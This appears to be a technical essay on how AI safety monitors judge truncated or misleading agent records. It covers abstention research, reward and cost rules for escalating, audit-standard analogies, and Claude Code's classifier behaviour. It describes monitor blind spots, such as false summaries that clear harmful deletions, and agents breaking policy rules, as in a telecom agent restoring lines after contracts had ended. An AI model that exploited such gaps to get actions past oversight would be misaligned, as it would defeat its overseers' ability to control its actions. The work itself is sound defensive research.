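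Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were supposed to excel. When the researchers gave the models more room to reason, accuracy on answerable questions rose, but abstention stayed the same or fell. The models' reasoning often contained doubts, but the final answer was definite, and sometimes the models made up the missing detail. The researchers suspect that the reward in this kind of training encourages confident answers.

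Later work also suggests that reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions, even though they wrote at least as much reasoning about them. Versions of the same models without reasoning training did not show this gap, so the paper attributes it to that training and proposes a different reward to correct it. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, reports that prompting models to think first made the smallest ones slightly better at abstaining and the larger ones worse.

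Claude Code's classifier and other monitors reason before they confirm a block. Reasoning may well help a monitor weigh the evidence it has, but these results suggest that it won't make the monitor more likely to report that evidence is missing, and may make it less likely.

Instructions can help a great deal when the gap is obvious. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when to abstain, and it made models abstain more often without causing many needless abstentions. In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and to admit what it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. With that instruction, Llama withheld answers on 7% of the parts the material did cover.

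Instructions seem to work less well when the gap is small. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested three leading models on 53 puzzles from a linguistics olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from example sentences and their translations, then translates new sentences. Majmudar and Filatova deleted one example from each puzzle and told the models to abstain if the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained, even when the deleted example was the only one that contained a necessary word. Some of these failures to abstain were reasonable, because the models often still answered correctly, perhaps by remembering the published puzzle or inferring the missing word from related forms.

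Whether a model abstains when evidence is missing also depends on the form of the question. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) replaced each question's passage with one from an unrelated question. On answerable questions from SQuAD2, a general reading test, GPT-4o then abstained every time. On BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, all six models tested answered every question, usually with "no". On PubmedQA, which is also biomedical but has "maybe" as one of its ordinary answers, GPT-4o again abstained every time.

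These datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But monitors typically answer yes or no, as in *Classifier Context Rot*. If the question is whether the agent did harm, a monitor that habitually answers "no" clears the agent. A monitor that should abstain probably needs "insufficient evidence" as one of its ordinary answers, not just as an option mentioned in a note about exceptions.

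Wen and colleagues also found that models abstained more readily when the text was irrelevant than when there was no text at all. When given no text, GPT-4o abstained on only 40% of the answerable SQuAD2 questions. A truncated record fits neither case, because it has plenty of text about the right server and backup, so nothing in it looks out of place.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

A bad summary can give the monitor a false permission rather than leave one out. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested how three small models handle these two problems, using the same questions with different supporting texts. In the missing condition, the model received five passages on the topic that did not contain the answer. In the misleading condition, one of the five passages had originally contained the answer, but Setiawan had replaced the answer with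 a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a different singer.

When explicitly told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of the questions in the missing condition but 41.6% in the misleading condition. Of the answers in the misleading condition, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Telling the models to reason about sufficiency first made little difference. In a sense, the models followed the instruction in both conditions, because the misleading passage contained enough information to answer, although that information was false. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency has the same limit, since it deliberately counts a text with a wrong answer as sufficient.

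Setiawan also tried two checks that use the model's own knowledge. In one, the model answered the question again without any passages, and the system abstained if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions the system answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. The other check used a separate model to look for contradictions between the passages and the answer from memory. It kept more correct answers, but failed when the model's memory contained the same error as the passage.

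Neither check would help with the summary "User approved removing old backups", because a model may have learned who sang a song but has no record of what this user wrote in this session. An instruction to abstain on insufficient evidence therefore protects a monitor reasonably well against obvious gaps but hardly at all against false summaries. To catch those, the monitor needs links back to the source. Setiawan's models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be more skeptical, but they would also lack the user's message.

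### Making training data by deletion

A developer can create training examples by deleting text from complete records that already have a correct verdict. For example, in the full backup session, the user forbids the deletion in event 31, the agent deletes the backup anyway, and reviewers have labelled the session harmful. The developer makes two copies of this session. In one, software removes event 31 and any later message that repeats the refusal, and the label changes to "insufficient". In the other, software removes a similar amount of test output from the same part of the session, and the label stays "harmful". Both copies carry the same kind of marker.

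If the developer made only the first copy, every cut record in the training data would be labeled insufficient and every complete record would have a verdict. The monitor could then get a perfect score by abstaining whenever it saw a marker, without reading anything else. In use, it would abstain on almost every long session, because software cuts almost all of them. With both copies, the marker appears equally often with each label, so it doesn't help the monitor decide when to abstain. The monitor has to check whether the user's refusal is still in the text, which is the difference between the copies.

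The developer should do the same with sessions in which the user gave permission. Otherwise every insufficient record would come from a harmful session, and the monitor could learn to treat a gap as a sign of harm.

The labels also have to be based on what the monitor can read. Suppose that in another session the user never mentioned the backup, and the software removed one irrelevant test result. If the marker indicates only that an event is missing, the monitor's input could be identical to its input in the session with the missing refusal. Both sessions then need the label "insufficient", because labelling them differently would require the monitor to guess. If the marker also lists what kind of material is missing, the inputs differ and the labels can too, which is another reason to use detailed markers.

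To choose what to delete, the developer has to find the evidence on which the verdict depends. Majmudar and Filatova did this with a simple count. For each example sentence j in a puzzle, the question damage score is

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j

Deleting an example with a score above 0 should make at least one question unanswerable. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one such example, and the other 7 had enough repetition that no single deletion made a question unanswerable.

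Matching words is only an approximation, as the models' correct answers on supposedly unsolvable puzzles show. In an agent's record, a refusal may also survive in other words, such as the agent's note that it will leave last month's backup alone. The developer can test each cut copy by giving it to several reviewers who haven't seen the original. If they still reliably reach the right verdict, the copy still contains enough evidence.

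Large deletions are easier to make, but a monitor learns less from them. For three of the datasets in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question. A monitor trained on records missing nearly all their text might learn to recognize very short records and still overlook one missing message among 400.

### Shortcuts in training and an early detector

Models do learn shortcuts of this kind. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* describes models trained on examples of when to abstain. They seemed to learn the task, but simple text classifiers that had no information about the robot's surroundings did equally well. Certain words in the question, such as "who" and "design", largely determined whether the models abstained. The models gave the same answer when asked the same question in different scenes.

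The equivalent for a monitor would be to abstain whenever the action is a deletion, or whenever there is a marker, whatever else the record contains. A developer can test for this in the same way, by training a simple classifier on only the marker, the length of the record and the proposed action. If the classifier predicts the labels about as well as the monitor does, the monitor may not be using the evidence. The data should then include more pairs in which the action and the marker are the same and only the evidence differs.

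There is also a way to get labels without deciding by hand which evidence matters. Liu, You and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Multimodal Situations with Insufficient Context and Abstaining from Baseless Predictions*, built a detector called CARA for questions about images. Many of the images were frames from videos, so the researchers could recover what happened just before and after. They trained one model with this extra context and one without it, and labelled each question by comparing the two:

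- insufficient, if the model with context was right with confidence above 0.7 and the model without it was wrong with confidence below 0.5
- sufficient, if both models were right with confidence above 0.7

They left out all other questions and trained CARA on the rest. CARA itself saw only the image and the question, never the extra context.

On human-checked test sets, CARA was 75.7% accurate for one dataset and 73.1% for another, while two simpler methods scored between 50% and 55%. A version trained on the first dataset scored 64.6% on the second, but one trained on the second scored only 54.1% on the first. This uneven transfer suggests that a detector trained on coding sessions might not work on payments.

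A developer could label agent records in the same way, by running a monitor on the full record and on a copy with parts removed. However, Liu and colleagues' rule discards every case in which the model without context was wrong and confident, and those are the most important cases for a monitor. If the software removes the part of the record where permission for a deletion was withdrawn, the monitor still reads the original permission and will probably clear the deletion with high confidence. The developer would have to keep these confident errors, even though some of them will have nothing to do with the missing context.

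### What training to abstain costs

Training can make models abstain more, but so far it has also made them abstain when they shouldn't. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. For Mistral 3, training could raise the abstention rate, but the model then gave fewer correct answers.

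*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off for two models trained with the Trust-Align method. The table compares each with the model it came from.

| Model | Abstains when it should | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| 3B, after training | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| 7B, before training | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| 7B, after training | 89.7% | 24.5% |

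After training, the two models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration in the study attempted at least 78.7%. The 3B model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which it had answered correctly before training. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it.

These models are small, and training on the pairs of cut copies described above might work better because it penalizes needless abstention directly. But a developer should still expect some trade-off, and has to decide how many needless abstentions to accept for each wrong verdict avoided.

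### A reward for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If a correct verdict earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining never pays, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. A better rule gives +1 for a correct verdict, 0 for abstaining and −k for an error. If the monitor is correct with probability p, a verdict earns on average

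p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, only if

p > k / (k + 1)

The monitor should return a verdict when its confidence is above 50% for k = 1, 90% for k = 9, and 99% for k = 99.

This treats all errors alike, but wrongly clearing a harmful action may be much worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. The developer can set separate penalties, a for wrongly clearing and b for wrongly flagging. Let q be the probability that the action is harmful. Clearing earns (1 − q) − aq on average, and flagging earns q − b(1 − q). Therefore

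- clearing beats abstaining if q < 1 / (a + 1)
- flagging beats abstaining if q > b / (b + 1)

With penalties a = 99 and b = 9, the monitor should clear if the chance of harm is below 1%, flag if it is above 90%, and abstain in between. Abstaining is the best choice for some range of probabilities if a times b is greater than 1. Otherwise, either clearing or flagging is always at least as good.

Suppose users have forbidden 30% of deletions like the one in the backup example. Clearing would earn an average of 0.7 − 99 × 0.3 = −29, and flagging would earn 0.3 − 9 × 0.7 = −6, so abstaining, which earns 0, is best. If the monitor then reads the missing message and finds a clear refusal, q rises to nearly 1 and flagging earns almost 1 point.

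To apply this rule, the developer scores each verdict against the full record, even though the monitor reads only the incomplete copy. A monitor that flags a deletion when the user's refusal is missing from its copy therefore gains a point by luck. Training discourages such guesses only if the data also includes enough sessions in which the missing message gave permission. If users had forbidden 95% of the deletions in the training data, flagging every deletion with a missing message would gain points on average, and the monitor would keep doing so in a workplace where users had permitted most of them.

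The reward of 0 for abstaining also leaves out the follow-up work that somebody usually has to do. If the reward is −c instead, to account for that work, the threshold for returning a verdict falls to (k − c) / (k + 1). With k = 9 and c = 1, the threshold is 80% instead of 90%.

Liu and colleagues evaluated CARA with a score of this type, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. CARA beat both simpler methods on both models tested, at all three levels of accepted risk. The researchers used the score to measure performance, not as a training reward.

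A developer can also set a threshold for abstaining without retraining the monitor. Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to predict which answers would be wrong, based on the answering model's own confidence and a rater's judgment of whether the text was sufficient. The system abstained when the small model predicted a wrong answer, and the share of correct answers among the questions it answered rose by up to 10%. Abstaining on every insufficient text would have been simpler, but it would have lost many correct answers, because the models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly.

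With this arrangement, the developer can require more confidence for deleting a backup than for editing a draft, and can change either threshold at any time. It would not help with a withdrawn permission, because the monitor would be confident and the rater would find a clear permission in the text.

### Checking a claimed gap

If a monitor abstains on the grounds that evidence is missing, someone with the full record can check whether it is. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates two relevant cases in its list of ten ways agents fail. In "insufficient context", essential information was missing from the model's input, while in "context miss", the information was in the history and the model overlooked it. The model's output may be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to compare the input with the history.

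The same comparison works for a monitor if it states what evidence is missing. "Insufficient evidence" is hard to check, but if the monitor writes "I have no user message about last month's backup", a checker can search for that message, first in the monitor's input and then in the full log.

| Where the checker finds the message | What went wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In the monitor's input | The monitor overlooked it | Run the monitor again and point to the message |
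| In the full log only | The software left it out | Add the message and run the monitor again |
| In neither | The user never wrote it, or nobody logged it | Ask the user |

If the message was only in the full log and the monitor returns a well-supported verdict on the second run, the missing message was why it abstained the first time. If it still abstains, either something else is missing or the monitor abstains too easily.

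Software can do most of the comparison if it numbers every event and records which ones it sent to the monitor. Deciding whether a message answers the monitor's question takes judgment, and models are not yet reliable at this kind of diagnosis. Bi and colleagues built a system that turns an agent's run into a structured graph and then checks separately for each type of failure. They tested it on 303 runs with inserted failures, and the types it reported included the inserted one in 42% to 46% of cases. A single model given the whole run and the same list of types did so in 18% to 21%. These figures cover all ten types, and looking for one named message should be easier.

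The developer also needs to check the monitor when it doesn't claim that evidence is missing. The developer can take a sample of cut records that the monitor cleared, rerun the monitor on the full versions, and count how often the verdict changes. To measure needless abstention, the developer can remove only irrelevant text from records that the monitor judges correctly when they are complete, and count how often it abstains. Setiawan similarly counted abstentions only on questions that the model could answer with good evidence. Otherwise, a weak model would seem overcautious for abstaining on questions that it would have got wrong anyway.

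Developers can use the results of these checks for training, but only where the full record can settle whether the monitor was missing evidence. If the user approved the deletion by phone, the checker will find no message in the log, even though the monitor was right that it lacked evidence. Scoring the monitor's report as false would teach it to stop reporting gaps that only the user can fill.

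## Choosing between clearing, abstaining, escalating and flagging

Searching the full log for a missing message takes effort, and most sessions with gaps are harmless, so a developer needs a rule for which sessions justify a search. That depends on how likely a session is to be harmful when the monitor has found nothing wrong in what is left of the record, and on how serious a mistake would be.

### How likely harm is when the visible part looks benign

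The calculation needs four quantities:

- π, the base rate of harmful sessions
- m, the miss rate on the visible part, meaning the share of harmful sessions in which the text that the monitor can read looks benign
- s, the share of harmless sessions in which that text looks benign
- r, how many times likelier a gap is in a harmful session than in a harmless one

Suppose a share g of harmless sessions has a gap, so a share rg of harmful sessions does too. Of all sessions, π × rg × m are harmful, have a gap and look benign, while (1 − π) × g × s are harmless, have a gap and look benign. To get the probability of harm, divide the harmful ones by the total. The g cancels out, leaving

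P(harm) = πmr / (πmr + (1 − π)s)

So the overall frequency of gaps doesn't matter. If r is 1, the answer is the same whether 1% or 90% of sessions have a gap.

This example uses assumed numbers. One session in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions when the record is complete and 50% when it has a gap, and 99% of harmless sessions look benign either way. Out of a million sessions with complete records, 100 of the 1,000 harmful sessions and 989,010 of the 999,000 harmless ones look benign, so the chance that a benign-looking session is harmful is about 1 in 9,900. With a gap and r = 1, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

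Both figures are lower than the base rate, so a benign-looking record is still reassuring when it has a gap, though much less so than a complete one. If gaps are three times as common in harmful sessions, the chance of harm is about 1 in 660, which is higher than the base rate. This happens whenever r is greater than s/m, which is about 2 here.

### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule for declining to decide comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied pattern recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version of the rule that assigns a penalty to each wrong classification and each rejection. The system should reject a case when the expected penalty for classifying it is higher than the penalty for rejecting it.

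For a monitor that has found nothing wrong, classifying the session means clearing it, and rejecting it can mean escalating it. Let L be the loss from clearing a harmful session and C the cost of a review. If the review always finds the harm in time to prevent it, the monitor should escalate when

P(harm) × L > C

The table assumes a loss of $100,000 and a review cost of $20.

| Record | Miss rate | r | Probability of harm | Expected loss from clearing | Cheaper choice |
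|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | does not apply | 0.010% | $10 | Clear |
| With a gap | 50% | 1 | 0.051% | $51 | Escalate |
| With a gap | 50% | 3 | 0.151% | $151 | Escalate |

With these costs, a review is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000. If a small gap raised the miss rate from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would be about $15, so the monitor should still clear the session. The miss rate has to reach about 20% before a review is worth $20.

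The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With r = 1, the monitor should clear the gapped record if the loss is below about $40,000, and escalate even the complete record if it is above about $198,000. Clearing the gapped record is also cheaper if the base rate is below about 1 in 2,500. Developers rarely know the base rate that well, so I would trust the rule more for ranking records than for deciding close cases.

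 The rule also assumes a perfect reviewer, and reviewers who miss some harm make each review worth less.

A stronger model could do the review for much less than a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 costs about $12 per 1,000 short judgments at low reasoning effort. Reading a long transcript would cost more, but even at $1 a review, the complete record would be worth escalating too if the stronger model caught everything. But a stronger model given the same truncated record would also lack the missing message, so paying for a review of that record is worthwhile mainly if the reviewer can get the missing text.

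### Where the probabilities come from

Chow's paper also relates the error rate to the rejection rate, so a developer can calculate one from the other. Suppose the developer raises the threshold for escalation from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500, and the monitor now clears 10,000 sessions it would previously have escalated. Each of those sessions had a chance of harm between the two thresholds, so the developer can estimate, without anyone labelling a session, that two to four of them are harmful.

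The estimate depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. A developer could likewise tune the thresholds for clearing and flagging separately, and would probably want to tune them again for records with gaps.

Asking the monitor how confident it is would be a poor way to get the probabilities. *JEV-as-a-Judge* notes that language models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Every model judge it tested performed close to chance on prose without a reference answer, but was still confident.

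*Trust or Escalate* (2024) calibrates the threshold instead. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is above a level chosen to guarantee a certain rate of agreement with the majority of human annotators. The method also extends to a series of judge models. For a monitor, the annotators would need to have read the full record. If they had read the same truncated copy as the monitor, the guarantee would only cover agreement with people who hadn't seen the missing message either.

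### When a gap is itself evidence

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a statistician can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. For Bayesian inference, which the formula above performs, he gave two conditions. The first is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a gap depends only on things the statistician can observe, and not on what the missing data contained. Despite the name, some items can be more likely to go missing than others. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls the stricter case, where every item has the same chance, "missing completely at random". The second condition is that the parameters of the process that removes data are distinct from those the statistician wants to estimate.

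Truncation by length usually doesn't depend on what the removed text says. In the backup session, for example, the software keeps or cuts event 31 based on the record's length, which the monitor can know. The cut removes evidence about the deletion but is not itself evidence. It gives the monitor a reason to abstain or escalate, but not to flag.

This is true even if harmful sessions tend to be longer and therefore have three times as many gaps. Length is then evidence of harm, as it would be in a complete record. A monitor that has already taken length into account shouldn't also count the gap, or it will multiply the odds of harm by nine instead of three. The developer can avoid this double counting by measuring r among sessions of similar length.

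Other gaps depend on what happened in the session. For example, a destructive command might fill a disk and stop the logging program, so logs would break off more often after destructive commands than after harmless ones. Someone might also remove entries on purpose. Gaps like these raise the probability that the session was harmful and can support a flag.

They rarely justify a flag by themselves. In the worked example, r = 3 gives a probability of harm of 0.15%, so if the monitor flagged every such session, more than 99.8% of the flags would be wrong. r would have to be about 18,000 to reach 90%, the flagging threshold in the earlier reward example. A much smaller r is enough when harm is more likely to begin with. If users forbid 30% of deletions like the one in the backup example, and the visible text is the same either way, an r of 21 raises the probability to 90%.

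A developer can also easily underestimate r. Suppose 60% of harmful sessions and 20% of harmless ones have gaps, so r is 3. With the miss rates in the example, the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions with complete records but only half of those with gaps. About 45% of the harmful sessions it catches therefore have gaps, and a developer who estimated r from the caught sessions would get 2.3. Reviewing a random sample in full would avoid this bias, but with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it takes about 10,000 reviews to find ten harmful sessions, which would cost $200,000 at $20 per review.

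### How auditors report missing evidence

Auditors face a similar choice when a company can't or won't show them something. Under *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, what they must report depends on whether they found a misstatement or lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive" (roughly, whether they extend beyond particular items in the accounts).

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
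|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks sufficient evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In auditing, the closest equivalent to a flag is an adverse opinion, which an auditor can give only after obtaining sufficient evidence of misstatement. Missing evidence, however much there is, can justify at most a disclaimer, in which the auditor expresses no opinion. It seems right to restrict monitors in the same way, so that missing context alone can't justify a flag.

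An auditor who lacks evidence on one matter can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of that matter and explains why the evidence was unavailable. A monitor that can answer only yes or no has no equivalent, but one allowed a fuller answer could report that it found nothing harmful in the backup session, except that it could not determine whether the user had permitted the deletion. This is more useful to a reviewer than abstaining on all 400 events.

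The standard also requires auditors to try to fill the gap. They ask management to lift any restriction it has placed on the audit that would probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. If management refuses, they generally inform the people who oversee the company and look for another way to get the evidence. If another procedure provides enough evidence, the failed one doesn't count as a limitation.

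The cause of the gap matters too, much as it does in Rubin's account. The accounting records may have been lost through events outside the company's control, or management may have kept the auditor from watching a stock count. Under the standard, a restriction by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk, but it doesn't count as proof of fraud.

Auditors who disclaim an opinion must also say that they were engaged to audit the accounts, rather than that they have audited them. A developer could likewise count a session as reviewed only if the monitor did not abstain. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's latest version of the standard, keeps the same choice between qualifying and disclaiming for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

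### A ledger of what the evidence establishes

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes reporting on each requirement separately. The report takes the form of a ledger, which gives every requirement one of three statuses:

- **Established:** the evidence meets a standard that the assessor set for this requirement.
- **Addressed but not established:** one of the methods in use could decide the requirement, but the evidence falls short.
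- **Unaddressed:** none of the methods in use can decide it.

For each requirement that is not established, the ledger also records a reason, such as an observed violation, missing evidence or an unconfirmed assumption.

Huang applied this to 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for a telecom company, using 20 rules from the company's policy. The agent never broke seven of the rules, so the ledger lists them as established, but only for those runs. It broke each of the other 13 at least once. One of these forbids restoring a phone line after a record has shown that its contract has ended, and the agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. Huang replayed those 30 requests through a gate, which rejected them all. The ledger therefore lists that rule as established with the gate, provided every request goes through it, and as not established without it. It lists whether the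 contracts had really ended as unaddressed, because no method could check anything beyond the records.

Here is what a ledger might look like for the backup session, if the software had removed event 31 and the directory listing.

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran no commands on other servers | Established | The monitor read every command |
| The user permitted the deletion | Addressed but not established | Event 31, a user message, is missing |
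| The deleted file was last month's backup | Addressed but not established | The directory listing is missing |
| Nobody objected by phone | Unaddressed | No log covers phone calls |

The reason for a status matters as much as the status itself, because "addressed but not established" covers both a known violation, which can support a flag, and missing evidence, which usually can't.

A ledger also makes it harder to read too much into a clean result. Four methods together flagged 407 of Huang's 456 runs. Huang warns that the other 49 "are not evidence of compliance", because every method can miss failures it wasn't built to find. One of the four, a monitor trained to predict failed outcomes, caught 161 of 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

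A test can find no violations of a rule even if the rule is sometimes broken. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message, but the runs covered only 114 separate tasks. Huang calculates that the true violation rate could be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, showing that fewer than 1 in 5,000 cleared sessions are harmful would take about 15,000 independent reviews that find no harmful cases.

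### If every record is incomplete

One objection is that every record lacks something, so a monitor that treats missing evidence as a reason to escalate should apparently escalate everything.

The cost rule doesn't have this consequence. The 10% miss rate on "complete" records already includes the effect of evidence missing from every record. Only an additional gap can change the decision, and in the example it has to raise the miss rate to about 20%. A developer can estimate the effect of different gaps by taking complete records of harmful sessions, removing one kind of material at a time, and counting how many more sessions the monitor misses.

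For an individual record, the corresponding test is materiality, the earlier test of whether anything plausible in the gap would change the verdict. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can change the decision if the applicant has a job, but without a job the application fails either way. To test whether a condition matters, one can set it in turn to satisfied, not satisfied and unknown, keep the other conditions fixed, and see whether the decision changes.

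Variations on the backup example give different answers under this test.

| What the monitor can read | What is missing | Could the gap change the verdict? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the backup, and no visible message mentions it | A user message | Yes | Fetch the message or escalate |
| Just before the deletion, the user clearly told the agent to delete that backup | An earlier user message | No, the later instruction overrides it | Clear |
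| Just before the deletion, the user told the agent to keep that backup | An earlier user message | No, the later instruction overrides it | Flag |
| The user permitted the deletion, and nothing was missing after that except test output | Output from an unrelated test | No | Clear |

Materiality answers the objection, but it won't keep escalations rare in every workplace. If agents often delete things late in long sessions and the software often removes user messages, many of the gaps will be material.

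The cost rule also sets the acceptable chance of error. If a harmful session would cause a $100,000 loss and a review costs $20, a gap is material when the chance of a harmful session exceeds 1 in 5,000. For a $1,000 loss, the threshold is 1 in 50. If users forbid 30% of such deletions and the lost backup is worth $1,000, clearing costs $300 on average, far more than the $20 review, so the missing message is material.

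*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) discusses a related measure, the same-decision probability, which is the chance that someone who knew the missing facts would have made the same decision. It is close to 100% for listing files and 70% for clearing the backup deletion. The measure doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong decision, so a developer would still have to decide how high it should be for each kind of action.

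The paper also shows why a monitor should consider all the missing information together. In its example, learning only one missing fact raises the probability of a conclusion to 0.42, and learning only the other raises it to 0.44, but learning both makes the conclusion more likely than not. Similarly, one missing message might say "delete everything I've marked as old", and another might mark last month's backup as old. Neither message permits the deletion without the other. Auditors face the same problem, and in extremely rare cases they must disclaim an opinion because several uncertainties could interact, even if they have enough evidence about each one.

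Models are not yet good at judging materiality. Zhang and colleagues asked a model with 4 billion parameters whether changing a piece of evidence could change a decision. It was right in about 60% of 207 cases without special training and 68% with it. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. Larger models may do better, but the test was easier than a monitor's task because the model could read the evidence in question. For common actions, it is probably safer to have software judge materiality from a fixed list. The list could, for instance, count a missing user message as material for any deletion unless a later message settles the matter.

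### Fetching the missing text first

A monitor can try to fill a material gap before escalating to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests a judge that decides whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the judge is confident, it gives a verdict. Otherwise the software searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. It abstains only if it is still too uncertain, and a person would then take over.

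The researchers set both confidence thresholds using examples with known answers, to keep the share of wrong verdicts below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, one judge could give verdicts on 7% of the questions in one benchmark without searching and 82% with searching. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, searching made the judge less certain.

With a limit of 10%, the same judge gave verdicts on only 2% of the questions, even with web search. A monitor that clears dangerous actions would need a much stricter limit than that. But the log of the backup session contains the exact message that the monitor lacks, whereas a web search may return nothing useful.

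In the worked example, restoring the missing text turns a gapped record into a complete one. If the session still looks benign, the expected loss from clearing it falls from $51 to about $10, and a $20 review is no longer worthwhile. Let f be the cost of fetching the text and p the chance of finding it. Fetching first costs about f + 10p + 20(1 − p) on average, compared with $20 for an immediate review, so it is cheaper if

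f < 10p

A lookup that costs 10 cents is worth doing if it succeeds more than 1% of the time. If the possible loss were much larger, the session would need a review even with a complete record, but the reviewer would still need the text.

Finding event 31 will usually let the monitor clear or flag the backup deletion. If nobody kept the message, a gate can ask the user, while an offline monitor can abstain on that point and name the missing event. If the message turns out to be about something else, the gap no longer matters, and the monitor has to decide whether a request to free up space covers deleting a backup.

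## How deployed reviewers behave when they cannot read the whole record

When a record grows too long for a deployed gate to read in full, an action is already waiting for its decision. Claude Code holds the action and tries to shorten the conversation until its classifier can read it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shortens the record beforehand and tells its reviewer to be wary of what is missing. *Canary*, a design from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, checks text before an agent reads it and blocks anything on which too few of its models agree.

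### When a conversation is too long for Claude Code's classifier

As of November 2026, Claude Code doesn't run an action if the conversation is too long for the classifier to check it. According to Anthropic, the agent gets a message that the action "was not reviewed and did not run", and Claude Code starts compacting the conversation. If compaction works, the user doesn't have to do anything.

If Claude Code can't compact the conversation on its own during an interactive session, the user gets an ordinary permission prompt for that action. In a non-interactive run, such as an overnight script, there is usually nobody to prompt, so the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with its other work. A background subagent in such a run may instead get an error message about the transcript exceeding the classifier's context window.

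The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Error reference* described a different order. Claude Code prompted the user immediately and suggested compaction to help with later actions. A non-interactive run stopped, because "the transcript only grows and retrying cannot succeed".

Automatic compaction removed that reason for stopping, but it also means Claude Code asks the user less often. If the backup session had exceeded the classifier's context window in May, Claude Code would have asked the user, the one person who knew whether the deletion was allowed. In November, it would have asked only if compaction had failed.

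Many Claude Code sessions now use server-side review, in which Anthropic's servers check actions while they process the agent's own requests. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that this became the default on 19 September 2026. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it "rather than run it unreviewed", as Anthropic puts it, even when the user is present.

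The denial includes the cause if Claude Code can determine it, such as a timeout or an overlong conversation, and indicates to the agent whether one retry could help. An overlong conversation leads to the same denial every time until it is shortened. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has compacted such conversations automatically on direct connections to Anthropic. If the server repeatedly returns no verdict, Claude Code ends the agent's turn, or the whole run if nobody is present. Users who want to decide for themselves have to leave auto mode.

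Sometimes the server doesn't review a session, for instance because a company's gateway drops the request for review. Claude Code then normally falls back to its own classifier. According to its release notes for 6 November, Anthropic (2026) removed that fallback for many sessions with telemetry turned off. In those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user about actions the server can't check, or denies them.

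A verdict can also cover a different command from the one that would run. Users can install hooks, small programs that run at set points and may edit a command. If a hook edits a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the edited version because the server reviewed only the original. The agent can then submit the edited version for a new review.

### "Not reviewed" and "judged unsafe"

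In all these cases the action doesn't run, just as if the classifier had blocked it. Claude Code still tells the agent whether the classifier actually blocked the action, because the agent should look for a safer route after a real block but should usually retry the same action after a timeout.

Anthropic gives different advice for each cause.

| Why there is no verdict | What to do |
|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded or unreachable | Retry after a few seconds, or do read-only work in the meantime |
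| The classifier's response is malformed | Retry, which usually works |
| A separate safety filter refused the classifier's request | Don't retry; the agent should do other tasks |
| The conversation is too long | Compact it |
| A hook changed the action after the review | Submit the action again |

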